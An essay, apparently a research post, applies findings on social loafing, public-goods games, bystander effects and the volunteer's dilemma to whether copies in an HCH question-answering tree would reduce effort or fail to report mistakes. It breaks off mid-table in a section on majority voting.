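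Kerr had people pump air until they reached a set target. Some worked individually, some had a capable partner who worked hard, and some had a capable partner who was lazy. People with the lazy partner pumped less than those who worked individually. To test whether they were merely copying their partner, Kerr had another group work for themselves beside an equally capable and equally lazy person whose output did not affect theirs. They kept pumping hard. People therefore slackened because they shared a result with the lazy partner, and the effect was particularly strong in men.

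People with a hardworking partner also pumped less than those who worked individually, apparently because the partner could reach the target without them. Jackson and Harkins (1985) found the reverse. Their participants shouted louder after learning that their partner had shouted louder in practice than her lung capacity would suggest, even though they thought nobody could measure their own contribution. This is called matching, where people adjust their effort to what they take to be a fair share. The results may conflict because Kerr's participants had a fixed target, beyond which more pumping was pointless, whereas a shout can always be louder. Questions in HCH are more like the pumping task, since a correct answer does not become more correct when a second person works on it.

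In a third pattern, social compensation, people work harder because they expect a partner to contribute too little. Williams and Karau (1991) found it in three experiments. People who generally distrusted others put in more effort. So did people who believed the task was related to intelligence and heard a partner say he would not try. People whose partner lacked the ability to do the task worked harder if they cared about the group's result and held back if they did not.

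People with a lazy partner worked less hard in Kerr's experiment but harder in one of Williams and Karau's. This is most likely because they didn't care about pumping air but did care about a test of intelligence. If so, a worker who discovers that a colleague is coasting may give up or take over the colleague's share, depending on how much she wants the job done.

### Whether the result matters

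Some experiments suggest that people loaf less, or not at all, when they care about the result. Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom (1986) asked students for their thoughts on a proposal to introduce compulsory final exams, either at their own college soon, at their own college in six years, or at another college. Students wrote fewer thoughts in pairs than individually, but pairs who would have to sit the exams wrote more than pairs who would not. Shepperd and Wright (1989) offered some students the chance to finish a tedious memorising task early if their group produced enough ideas. Those students worked as hard in anonymous groups as individually, while students without the offer loafed.

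Enjoying the work may also keep people from slackening. Petty, Cacioppo and Kasmer (1985) compared people who enjoy hard thinking with people who do not. On a mental task, those who enjoyed thinking worked as hard when they pooled their contributions as others did individually. On a physical task, they put in less effort than those who did not enjoy thinking, so it was interest in mental work rather than general conscientiousness that kept them from slackening.

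Torka and colleagues had expected the meaningfulness of a task to matter, and they may have failed to detect this only because it is hard to code how meaningful hundreds of different tasks were to the people who did them. But under the model, the expectation itself seems doubtful. If value multiplies everything else, doubling it doubles a person's motivation both in the group and when she works individually. In the invented example, a grade worth 20 instead of 10 raises her motivation from 7.2 to 14.4 when she writes individually and from 0.3 to 0.6 when she contributes a section that hardly matters, so the gap between the two grows from 6.9 to 13.8.

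Caring more about the result closes the gap between individual and group effort only if people working individually are already near their limit, so that caring more can raise effort only in the group. This may explain the experiments where incentives eliminated loafing. Caring more would not help a worker who sees almost no link between her effort and the result.

### A copy's reasons to slacken

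Only some of these causes can affect a copy in HCH, and much depends on how the copy above it posed the question. The following is inference from the experiments on people.

Helpers are mostly not anonymous in the ordinary sense, because the copy above can trace a bad answer to the helper that sent it. Whoever reads the final result, however, cannot trace an error to one of a million workers. Harkins and Jackson's experiment suggests that traceability is not enough, and that the copy above also needs something to compare the answer with. It may not have this if it asked because it did not know the answer. It can check a proof line by line, but an opinion on whether an argument is persuasive is harder to assess, so a copy could slacken on such a task even when its work is identifiable. Similarly, a copy that cannot tell whether its own answer is good cannot be motivated by the prospect of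 judging it favourably.

A copy that is the only one to receive its question is not redundant, like the student with a quadrant to herself, who stayed attentive even when anonymous. But nobody can compare its answer with another answer to the same question. If ten copies receive the question, their answers are easy to compare, but each copy is partly redundant. Harkins and Petty's results suggest that having a unique task or having comparable answers may each be enough to prevent slackening, so the riskiest arrangement gives the same question to many copies and merges their answers before anyone reads them individually, as in an anonymous vote.

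A copy could also wrongly think itself redundant. If it suspected that copies in other branches were proving the same lemma, as Vaniver expected, it might conclude that its own proof hardly mattered. But the copy that asked for the lemma must rely on that proof, because it never sees the others.

Dispensability in the broader sense is harder for a copy to escape because the tree is deep. The student's section had to affect only one report, but in the example tree, each of the six copies above a bottom copy may ignore its answer, correct it or never need it. If a copy believed that its answer had a 90% chance of making a difference at each step, the combined link would be 0.9⁶, or 0.53. At 50%, it would be 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. These numbers are invented, like the student's, and the copy's guess might be as far off as the pizza odds were. Even so, a copy that cared only about the final answer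 would have more links to doubt than any volunteer in a laboratory, while one that wanted to give a good answer to the copy immediately above it would have just one.

The differences in ability that Kerr and Bruun created cannot arise among copies, which are equally able. No copy can slacken because it is the weak member whose score will not count, or because it can rely on a stronger one. Equal ability also removes the doorknob effect among copies with the same question, because a copy is unlikely to find what the others miss. A copy also cannot compensate for a partner that is unable to do the work, since if one copy is good enough, its partners are too.

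The sucker effect and matching depend on knowing how hard others are working. A copy knows nothing about copies in other branches and can judge its helpers only by the answers they send up. When one of those answers is slapdash, the copy knows that the helper could have done better, and Kerr's participants worked less hard in that situation. But a copy that wants the same outcome as its helper has less reason than they did to resent doing someone else's work. If it wants that outcome badly enough, it is more likely to respond like Williams and Karau's participants and redo the work.

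A copy at the bottom might not want it that badly. It may care a great deal about the original question but be unable to see how a step in a proof relates to it. The copy's interest in the step itself may therefore matter more than its concern for the original question. A person who enjoys checking proofs would have a reason to do it well even if she thought the answer would lead to nothing.

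## Does the loss keep growing as the group grows to millions?

Loafing experiments have mostly used very small groups. In the studies that Karau and Williams analysed in 1993, the median group had three people. Loafing grew with group size, but only by about 0.01 standard deviations for each extra member.

That slope can't hold for groups of a million, because it would predict a loss of 10,000 standard deviations. In the earlier example, where people solve 50 problems on average with a standard deviation of 10, they would stop working altogether in a group of about 500, and each would solve minus 99,950 problems in a group of a million. The true curve must flatten somewhere, but we can't tell where from groups of three.

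### A force that people divide among themselves

The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a curve that does flatten. In *The psychology of social impact* (1981), Latané treated social influence as a force whose strength depends partly on how many people exert it, with each additional person adding less than the one before. When several people are the target of the same force, they divide it among themselves. Each then feels an impact of

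I = s × N^(−t),

where N is the number of people who share the force, s is what one person would feel alone, and t is a number between 0 and 1. If t were 0.5, each of four people would feel half the pressure that one person feels, and each of a hundred would feel a tenth. Latané drew on evidence about stage fright, tipping and crowding in rats, among other things.

In rope pulling, the force is the experimenter's request to pull hard. Latané and colleagues predicted in 1979 that effort would fall along a curve of this kind. The sham groups, in which people only believed that others were working with them, allow a rough check. The table shows the curve extended to a million people, using the t that would produce the effort measured in one sham group.

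| Sham group | Measured effort | Implied t | Predicted effort among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, 2 people | 90% | 0.15 | 12% |
| Rope, 6 people | 86% | 0.08 | 31% |
| Shouting, 2 people | 82% | 0.29 | 2% |
| Shouting, 6 people | 74% | 0.17 | 10% |

The predictions range from 2% to 31% of full effort, and even the highest may be too low. The curves based on pairs predict 76% effort for six people on the rope and 60% for six people shouting, but the men managed 86% and 74%. Effort on the rope hardly changed between three people and six. If it stayed level in larger groups, each person in a group of a million would still pull at about 85% of full strength.

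It is also unclear what N would be in HCH. A copy gets its question from the copy above, which usually asks nobody else that question. If N counts the people who share a request, then N is one, and the copy feels the full force of the request. N is a million only if the copy thinks the original questioner is addressing the whole tree at once.

### Games with 40, 100 and 1,000 players

Economists have used public-goods games to study much larger groups. Each player receives some money or points and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by a fixed number and divide it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. A player can therefore benefit from the others' contributions while giving little or nothing, as a loafer does.

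*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reported 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Students received 50 tokens in each round, and most experiments lasted ten rounds. A student earned 1 cent for each token she kept. Each token she put in the group account paid every member, including her, a fixed fraction of a cent. When the fraction was 0.30, giving away a token cost her 0.7 cents whatever the group's size, but it earned the group a total of 1.2 cents if there were 4 members and 30 cents if there were 100.

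At 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. Most students played for extra course credit over several weeks, which made large groups affordable, but three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more.

In groups of a hundred, nearly four in ten students were giving nothing by the last round. Some of them had missed the round, which the software recorded as a contribution of zero. In the later rounds, students in these groups missed between 35% and 45% of decisions, but those in small groups with the same low return missed even more, up to 60%.

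Contributions did fall when each one produced less benefit. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) had found that larger groups gave less if the return to each member shrank as the group grew. In the later study, groups of 40 with a fraction of 0.03 gave about as little as groups of four had given at 0.30. In both cases a token was worth 1.2 cents to the whole group, barely more than if its owner had kept it. But the total benefit cannot be the whole explanation, because groups of four at 0.75 consistently gave more than groups of ten at 0.30, though a token was worth 3 cents to either group.

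In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) compared a group of 100 players with a group of 1,000. Each player received ten points a day for two weeks and could contribute any even number of them. Each contributed point produced ten points for the group, so the contributor got back a tenth of a point in the smaller group and a hundredth in the larger one. Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable, starting at a little under half the points, rising briefly and then slowly declining. However, the study had only one group of each size. The researchers also found the same pattern in random samples of 100 players from the large group, but those players had all seen the same average, so the samples are not independent tests.

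Pereda and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies with groups of up to 100. Weimann and colleagues found that contributions in large groups started at similar levels to those in small ones and declined in much the same way, even though each player got back only 2% to 4% of what she gave. Diederich and colleagues, who recruited from the general population, found that contributions declined more slowly in larger groups, while the share of people who gave nothing did not depend on group size.

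What players knew about the others had a clearer effect. In most groups, players saw the average contribution and tended to give moderate amounts. In two groups of 100, players saw only how many people had given each amount, and by the sixth round they had split into those who gave everything and those who gave nothing. A copy in HCH sees neither kind of summary, so it would have to base its expectations about the others on what it knows about itself.

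Larger groups can also cooperate less, depending on how the benefits of cooperation change with group size. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports experiments with two games. In a public-goods game where each player received half of every contribution, people contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. Cooperation fell as groups grew in the other game, where a player could pay to create a fixed benefit shared by all the other players. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, the published version, attributes the contrast to the way the benefits grow. Full cooperation brings each player more in a larger group in the first game, but in the second it brings each player the same amount and requires more people to cooperate.

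*Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) then tested a pool whose benefits rose quickly with the first contributions and more slowly after that. Groups of intermediate size cooperated most. This pool may be the closest match to HCH, where the first few copies to work on a question probably help more than the last few.

A large group can also contain small ones whose members watch each other. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups of about 39 people played a public-goods game, and after every round each player played a separate game with two neighbours. Players cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the whole group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had refused to cooperate with them. A copy also has only a few neighbours, the copy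 above it and its own helpers. But it finishes after answering one question, so its neighbours' response to poor work could not make it do better next time.

All these games measure willingness to give up money or points, which takes no concentration. Someone could be generous in a group of a thousand and still check a proof badly.

### Wikipedia after the block

Evidence about very large groups comes from Chinese Wikipedia, which lost many readers and contributors when the authorities in mainland China blocked it. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributions from those who could still use the site fell by 42.8% on average. If people slacken because others can do the work, these contributors should have done more after so many others lost access.

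Zhang and Zhu think contributors enjoy social benefits, which grow with the number of people they write for and with. The contributors who valued those benefits most also cut back most after the block. Contributors may also have cut back because much of the work on an encyclopedia is correcting and extending what others have written, and with fewer contributors there was less to respond to.

The Wikipedia result shows that a larger group can make people work harder if it gives their work a larger audience. A larger tree in HCH does not give a copy's answer a larger audience, because the answer still has one immediate reader and one person still receives the final result.

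### A drop in the bucket

A million other workers might discourage a copy in a different way, by making its contribution look tiny. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a similar effect in charity in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). People were less willing to send clean water to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to a camp of 11,000, even though the water could save 4,500 lives in either camp. The researchers argued that the value of saving a given number of lives should not depend on how many others remain unsaved, even if the effort looks like "a drop in the bucket".

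*Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) gave its name to the illusion that one's help is ineffective because there are others one cannot help. In the paper's first experiment, 94 Swedish students could donate some of the 70 kronor they had just earned. Students who read about one hungry child gave 26.5 kronor on average, while those who read about two children, only one of whom would get the money, gave 20.2.

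In a larger study, 543 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, the "warm glow" they would expect to feel if they helped a child. The average first rating was 54.9 when they saw only that child, 50.8 when they also saw one they could not help, and 47.1 when they saw six. The drop from 54.9 to 47.1 was a small effect (d = 0.24). The pattern held even when each person rated every scenario and could see that the help was the same.

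Västfjäll and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. When they replaced the six unhelped children with neutral shapes, the warm glow did not fall. When they used unpleasant pictures instead, such as one of a shark, it fell about as much as it did with the children. They concluded that bad feelings about one thing had reduced good feelings about another. They distinguished this effect from drop-in-the-bucket thinking because it also occurred when donors could help half the children or more.

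This makes the work less relevant to HCH than its name suggests. Seeing other copies busy with their own questions is not distressing, and the experiments never showed participants more than six children who could not be helped. Several of the key differences only just reached statistical significance, and most of the experiments measured how participants expected to feel rather than what they donated.

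The earlier findings behind this research have not replicated well. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, with mixed results, according to the entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* in FORRT's online record of replications. Three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect. Västfjäll and colleagues also drew on the claim that a single identified victim moves people more than other victims. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, a preregistered replication with 2,003 Americans, found no support for it. Neither replication tested pseudoinefficacy itself, but together they weaken the case that people reliably give up when the need is vast.

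### Two ways to add ten million copies

Larger groups seem to reduce effort mainly when they make each person harder to observe or less necessary, as they did in many loafing experiments. Kerr and Bruun's students also tried less hard as groups grew, even though they were identifiable, but only the best or worst score counted. In the public-goods games, where every contribution still counted, people in groups of 100 or 1,000 often gave at least as much as people in smaller groups. Nobody has tested a group of a million, so a number that large could still discourage people in itself.

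If visibility and need are what matter, the effect of a larger tree depends on where the new copies go. Adding a seventh level below the top of the example tree increases the number of copies from about 1.1 million to 11.1 million. Each copy still has its own question, and the copy above still reads its answer as one of ten. The only loss for a copy at the bottom is that its answer must now pass through seven other copies instead of six. If it has a 90% chance of making a difference at each step, its chance of affecting the final answer falls from 53% to 48%. At 50% per step, the chance halves from 1.6% to 0.8%, which is still a much smaller change than the tenfold growth in the number of copies.

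Suppose instead that the tree keeps its six levels but ten copies receive each question at the bottom. The total is about 10.1 million copies, almost as many as in the deeper tree. But each bottom copy now shares its question with nine others, which encourages it to slacken if somebody merges their answers before reading them. A copy told only that it was one of more than ten million could not tell which tree it was in. In the deeper tree, it might slacken because it wrongly assumed that nine others had the same question.

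## Do people feel less responsible when others could act?

In the loafing experiments, everyone had a job and some people put less effort into it. Bystander experiments study jobs assigned to nobody in particular, such as getting help for a stranger. A copy in HCH usually has its own job, which is to answer a question from the copy above it. But it may also notice something nobody asked about, such as a mistake in background notes that many other copies also received. Would it report the mistake or leave that to another copy?

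### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané planned their 1968 intercom experiment after the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese and none had called the police. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) argued in *The Kitty Genovese Murder* that the story usually told in psychology textbooks needs correction, or at least qualification. The experiment's results do not depend on whether that story is accurate.

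Each student thought she was joining a discussion of personal problems, but all the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had said he would not be listening. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave her room and report the emergency.

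The table covers 52 women. The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, for the chance that at least one of n listeners acts, where P is each listener's chance of acting.

| Other listeners she believed in | Reported by the end of the fit | Average time | Chance that someone would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

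Each woman was much less likely to report the seizure if she believed others could hear it. With more listeners, the man would have been about as likely to get help by the end of the seizure, because more people could have reported it, but he would have waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the women who believed they were the only listener had acted, while none of those who believed four others were listening had.

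The groups were small, and the 31% represents only four of 13 women. Every woman who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were also listening.

The women who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these women were still deciding whether to help. Nearly all the personality and background measures, including a scale of social responsibility, failed to predict who would act quickly. A conscientious copy might therefore hesitate too, although a study of about 65 people could have missed a weak link with personality.

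### Why people hold back

Diffusion of responsibility is only one reason people might do less when others are present. They may also fear looking foolish, or see that the others are calm and conclude that nothing is wrong.

Another experiment by Latané and Darley suggests that other people's calm can strongly discourage action. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on this research, describes how smoke seeped under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. Somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three, and only 10% of people reported it when they sat with two of the experimenters' helpers, who ignored the smoke. If three people had each acted as they would have alone, somebody would have reported it 98% of the time. The groups of three did much worse than one person alone, whereas people on the intercom, who could not see each other, would collectively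 have done about as well as one person.

Being watched can also encourage people to help. *Dual effects of implicit bystanders* (Garcia, Weaver and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Schwartz and Gottlieb (1976), who staged an assault. Some participants witnessed it alone, while others believed there were more witnesses in separate cubicles. Of those who were alone, 92% helped. Among the rest, 74% helped if they thought the others would learn what they had done, but only 39% did if they expected to remain anonymous. Fear of embarrassment would have made the anonymous participants more likely to help than those whose actions would be known.

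A copy sees nobody and works unobserved, so of the three explanations, only diffusion of responsibility readily applies to it. Its position is most like that of the anonymous witnesses in the cubicles. But a copy might still infer from its messages that others see no problem. If an argument has passed through several copies and none objected to a step, the next copy may take their silence as a sign that the step is sound.

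### Danger, and reminders to be good

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 people. On average, people helped less when others were present, with an effect of g = −0.35 (g is nearly the same as d). If helpfulness follows a bell curve, a random person who is alone would be more helpful than a random person in company about 60% of the time. The average reflects all three explanations, so the effect of diffusion of responsibility alone could be smaller.

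The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. *The Psychologist* reported an experiment by Fischer and others in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more alarmed. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says the meta-analysis shows that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, but the summary of the meta-analysis limits that claim to certain emergencies of this kind.

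A copy that finds a doubtful premise has no such alarm to make it act. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers. This may not apply to copies, because they attribute it to physical support, such as a friend helping to hold off an attacker, which copies cannot give each other. The effect was stronger when the others were only virtually present, as they are for a copy.

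Reminding people of their duty may not help much. In *Be Responsible?*, a field study of 259 pedestrians, a researcher dropped eight pens near someone walking alone. About 59% helped when nobody else was there, and 42% did when three bystanders did nothing. For some pedestrians, the researcher wore a shirt that said "Be Responsible", but this did not significantly increase helping or reduce the bystander effect. In a Japanese study of 867 people, covered by PsyPost, gratitude did make people more willing to help, but the bystander effect remained.

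### Less help from each, more help in total

The intercom figures show that a victim's chances of getting help can stay the same while each witness becomes less likely to act, and those chances can even improve. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by pulling an aggressor away or making calming gestures. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened.

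Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help (the chance of help divided by the chance of no help) by 1.10. Ten more bystanders would multiply the odds by 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6, raising an 83% chance of help to 93%. Philpot and colleagues also cite Stalder's (2008) reanalysis of older experiments, which found that larger groups gave more help when the bystanders could not see each other but knew that others were there.

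None of this refutes the bystander effect. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a larger crowd, and they had no comparable set of conflicts with a single witness. Their footage also came mostly from nightlife districts, where many bystanders may have been drinking.

The recordings reveal a weakness in the formula 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which assumes that people act independently. If each of 16 bystanders had independently had a 23% chance of intervening, only about 1.5% of the conflicts would have gone without help, but 9% did. Part of the gap arises because some crowds were small. But people in a crowd also react to the same scene and to each other, so when one person holds back, the others are more likely to hold back too. Copies might do this even more, since they think alike.

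### Feeling responsible

These experiments measured behavior, and researchers usually inferred from it that people felt less responsible. Some researchers have asked about responsibility directly. For *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, researchers in Spain had people read about a man abusing his partner, with the reader as either the only witness or one of several. Readers rated the bystander's responsibility at an average of 5.45 with one witness and 5.14 with more. The standard deviation was about 1.5, so the effect size (d) is only about 0.2. Readers' stated willingness to call the police or help the victim did not differ significantly. In a similar study, *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, the number of witnesses did affect both of those responses, but only slightly.

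The Spanish readers felt slightly less responsible but expected to act much the same. Darley and Latané's students acted differently when they thought others were listening, but said that those others had not affected them.

The closest evidence on joint work comes from Forsyth and colleagues (2002), as described in *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005). Groups of two, four, six and eight people completed a task together, and then each member divided 100 responsibility points among everyone in the group. The share people gave themselves fell roughly in proportion to group size.

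The scoring guarantees most of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people feel less responsible in larger groups. If eight people divide 100 points fairly, each must get 12.5, however responsible each of them feels. By the same arithmetic, a copy in the example tree would get 0.00009 points. The copy could accept that figure as its share of the final answer and still regard the proof in front of it as entirely its own work. Its share of the blame is also distinct from its sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something by one's own action.

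### Friends at dinner and names on an e-mail

In all these cases, the other people could have helped, but Garcia, Weaver, Moskowitz and Darley (2002) reported a similar effect when the others could not. They asked people to imagine winning a dinner for themselves and either one friend or ten, and then asked how many minutes they would volunteer for an experiment in another room. People who had imagined ten friends offered less time, although the friends had nothing to do with the request.

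If this is right, a copy might feel less responsible for its own question just from thinking about a million other copies, even though none of them has that question. But the experiment belongs to research on priming, in which a passing thought supposedly alters later behaviour, and several well-known priming results have failed to replicate. In their 2009 paper, Garcia and colleagues proposed that the effect shrinks or reverses when people imagine a group whose attention is on them. One test used a survey of 49,466 Americans. People in densely populated areas volunteered less, mainly if they were more self-confident than their friends, and the researchers took this self-confidence as a sign of feeling less scrutinised. Cities differ from small towns in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

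E-mail requests are closer to HCH, because recipients know of each other only through a list of names. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam e-mailed 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, posing as a student asking whether it had a biology faculty. According to HashOut (2007), a blog, 64% of people answered when theirs was the only name on the message, and about half did when it went to a group. Sole recipients were also twice as likely to give a very helpful answer.

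Blair and colleagues asked 400 graduate students for the web address of their university library, in a message that appeared to go to 1, 2, 15 or 50 people. When it appeared to go to 1 or 2 people, 36% of students replied, compared with 14% when it appeared to go to 15 or 50. Reply rates did not detectably differ between 1 and 2 recipients, or between 15 and 50. Diffusion of responsibility may not fully explain the drop, because a message to 50 strangers also looks more like spam. A long list would still have given the sender a better chance of getting at least one reply. If 15 people each have an independent 14% chance of replying, that chance is 90%.

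Two other studies that Blair and colleagues describe suggest when group size matters. Lewis and colleagues (2004) sent students a link to a survey, using the same four apparent group sizes, and found no difference in response rates. They suggested afterwards that people assume a survey needs many responses, so one person's reply does not make another's unnecessary. Markey (2000) asked for help in 400 chat rooms and waited longer when more people were present, but this pattern nearly disappeared when the request named one person. Markey did not assign the chat rooms at random, so busy rooms may have been slower for other reasons. Still, a subquestion in HCH has a single recipient, like a request that names one person.

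### The volunteer's dilemma

In an interview with Swearingen (2004), Barron said that economists model diffusion of responsibility as a volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. In this game, people could rationally do less as the group grows, even if they feel just as responsible.

Suppose that N people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and that anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. They decide at the same time without consulting each other. Someone who acts is sure of b − c. Someone who abstains loses nothing, but gains b only if someone else acts. If each of the others abstains with probability q, all N − 1 of them abstain with probability q^(N − 1), so the abstainer's expected gain is b × (1 − q^(N − 1)).

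If acting were clearly better, everyone would act and each would wish she had left it to the others. If abstaining were clearly better, nobody would act and each would wish she had. When everyone follows the same rule, the only stable outcome is one in which both choices are equally good:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N − 1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). The table shows the results when c is a tenth of b.

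| People who could act | Chance that each acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 2.3 | 10.0% |

A person who is alone always acts, since b is greater than c. As the group grows, the average number of volunteers rises slightly, but it also becomes more common for no one to volunteer. Each person in a pair is nearly certain to act, while in a huge crowd the number who act is small and varies by chance, so occasionally no one does.

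People seem to help more than the model predicts. In the intercom experiment, 38% of the women who thought one other person was listening had not acted by the end of the fit, which would make c/b equal to 0.38. The model then predicts that 21% of those who thought four others were listening would act, but 31% did. It also predicts that larger groups are less likely to produce any help at all, but the security camera footage showed the opposite. The street differs from the model, though, because people there can watch what others do before deciding, and it may take several of them to stop a fight.

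The game has other stable outcomes, in which one person always acts and the rest rely on her. These outcomes waste no effort and guarantee that someone acts, but interchangeable people cannot tell which of them should volunteer. Identical copies with identical information would have even less basis for choosing. Barron told Swearingen that the easiest way to resolve the dilemma is to designate who is responsible.

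*Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) explains the effect by embarrassment instead. It assumes that a helper feels proud if nobody disapproves and embarrassed if anybody does. Let r be the chance that any given person disapproves, and let embarrassment hurt x times as much as pride pleases. With N people who might disapprove, the probability that nobody does is (1 − r)^N, and the helper acts only if this is greater than x/(1 + x). If r is 12% and x is 2, the probability must be above two-thirds. It is 68% with three people and 60% with four, so she helps in front of three people but not four.

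In Ng and Clifton's model, if everyone dreaded embarrassment equally, they would all stop helping at the same crowd size. In real experiments, helping declines gradually as the group grows, and the model can reproduce this if people differ in how much they dread embarrassment. Ng and Clifton collected data from 42 studies, but most had tested only two or three group sizes, too few to distinguish their explanation from diffusion of responsibility. The model also fitted responses to an e-mail request poorly.

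The two models differ most when nobody is watching. The volunteer's dilemma still predicts that people will leave the work to others, whereas in Ng and Clifton's model they have no disapproval to fear. Schwartz and Gottlieb's anonymous witnesses helped least, which suggests that the volunteer's dilemma is the better guide to how copies would behave.

### A flaw that many copies can see

A copy has no reason to leave its own subquestion to another copy, although it may still put too little effort into it. But when several copies share flawed material, each may leave it to the others to report the flaw. Suppose that a copy puts the same wrong figure in the background notes to all ten of its subquestions. Any of the ten helpers could use some of its 15 minutes to point out the error, and one warning would be enough. If c/b is 0.1 and the helpers behave like the players in the dilemma, each speaks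 up with a probability of 23%, and the figure goes uncorrected 7.7% of the time. If only one helper received the figure but believes that all ten did, it still speaks up only 23% of the time, so the figure goes uncorrected 77% of the time.

If the copy at the top makes the mistake and every copy below passes it down, more than a million copies can see it. The model predicts about 2.3 reports, most of them from the bottom of the tree. A report from there must climb six levels to reach the top, and any of the five copies in between might assume the top copy has already heard. With a 90% chance of getting through at each step, a report reaches the top 53% of the time. This reduces the expected benefit of reporting to 0.53b, so the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.10 to about 0.19. If the reports succeed or fail independently, the chance that the top copy hears nothing is also about 19%.

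The e-mail experiment suggests a very different forecast. The reply rate fell from 36% to 14%, then stayed level between 15 and 50 recipients. If 14% of the copies reported the mistake however many there were, they would send about 156,000 reports, and the copies higher up would have to deal with a huge number of duplicates. No experiment has tested a crowd nearly that large, so either forecast could be badly wrong.

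In the basic model, at least, the chance that no one reports a flaw never exceeds c/b, whatever the size of the group, where c is the effort of reporting the flaw and b is the value each member places on correcting it. Copies that care a great deal about the final answer have a large b, and c is small because a short note takes little effort. If c is a thousandth of b and every copy notices the flaw, they all stay silent at most 0.1% of the time.

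## How much does one copy's mistake matter?

A copy might dismiss its mistake because there are a million other copies. Whether it is right to do so is largely a matter of arithmetic. The copies further up may rely on the wrong answer, catch it or outvote it.

### One wrong answer among a million

In the strictest case, the final answer is right only if every copy is right, and nobody catches mistakes. If each copy errs independently with probability e, the chance that the example tree contains no mistakes is (1 − e)^1,111,111. An error rate of one in a million would be superb for a person, but the tree would have only a 33% chance of containing no mistakes. At one in a thousand, the tree would contain about 1,111 mistakes on average, and the chance of none would be practically zero.

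One mistake is enough to ruin the answer in such a tree, but other copies may have ruined it already. If each of the others errs once in a million, they all get it right 33% of the time, so one more mistake makes a difference only 33% of the time. If each errs once in a thousand, one more mistake almost never makes a difference. A copy would therefore be correct to think that its own errors hardly matter when the others err that often.

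Real copies would catch some mistakes, because they read their helpers' answers. Say that a copy needs all ten answers to be right, replaces the wrong ones it spots, and makes a mistake of its own once in a thousand questions. The final answer is then wrong

- 0.2% of the time if each copy spots 95% of its helpers' wrong answers,
- 11% of the time if it spots 80%,
- 99.8% of the time if it spots 50%.

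A copy with ten helpers needs to catch about 90% of their wrong answers to keep errors rare however deep the tree is. It has ten chances to receive a wrong answer, so if it misses more than one in ten, wrong answers become more common at each level up. John von Neumann found something similar for machines in 1952. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) explains that a computer built from unreliable parts can keep its error rate below a fixed limit at any depth, provided it corrects errors between steps.

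A copy might spot 90% of wrong proofs, but probably not 90% of wrong opinions. Admitting failure does less damage than giving a wrong answer, because the copy above can ask again. Vaniver suggested in the discussion of paulfchristiano's post that a copy of Hugh could report back that he had made no progress.

Mistakes near the top are worse, since fewer copies can catch them and nobody checks the top copy. A badly worded question also wastes the work below it. If the top copy words one of its ten subquestions badly, 111,111 copies spend nearly 28,000 hours on the wrong problem, however careful they are.

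### Asking several copies the same question

Engineers often protect a system from unreliable parts by doing each job several times and taking the majority result. The table shows how this would affect the example tree if each copy errs once in a thousand questions and the majority's answer passes to the next level. In the last row, all five voters share one error in a hundred.

| Copies per question | Average number of wrong answers in the tree | Chance of no wrong answer |
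|---|---|---|
| One | 1,111 | practically zero |
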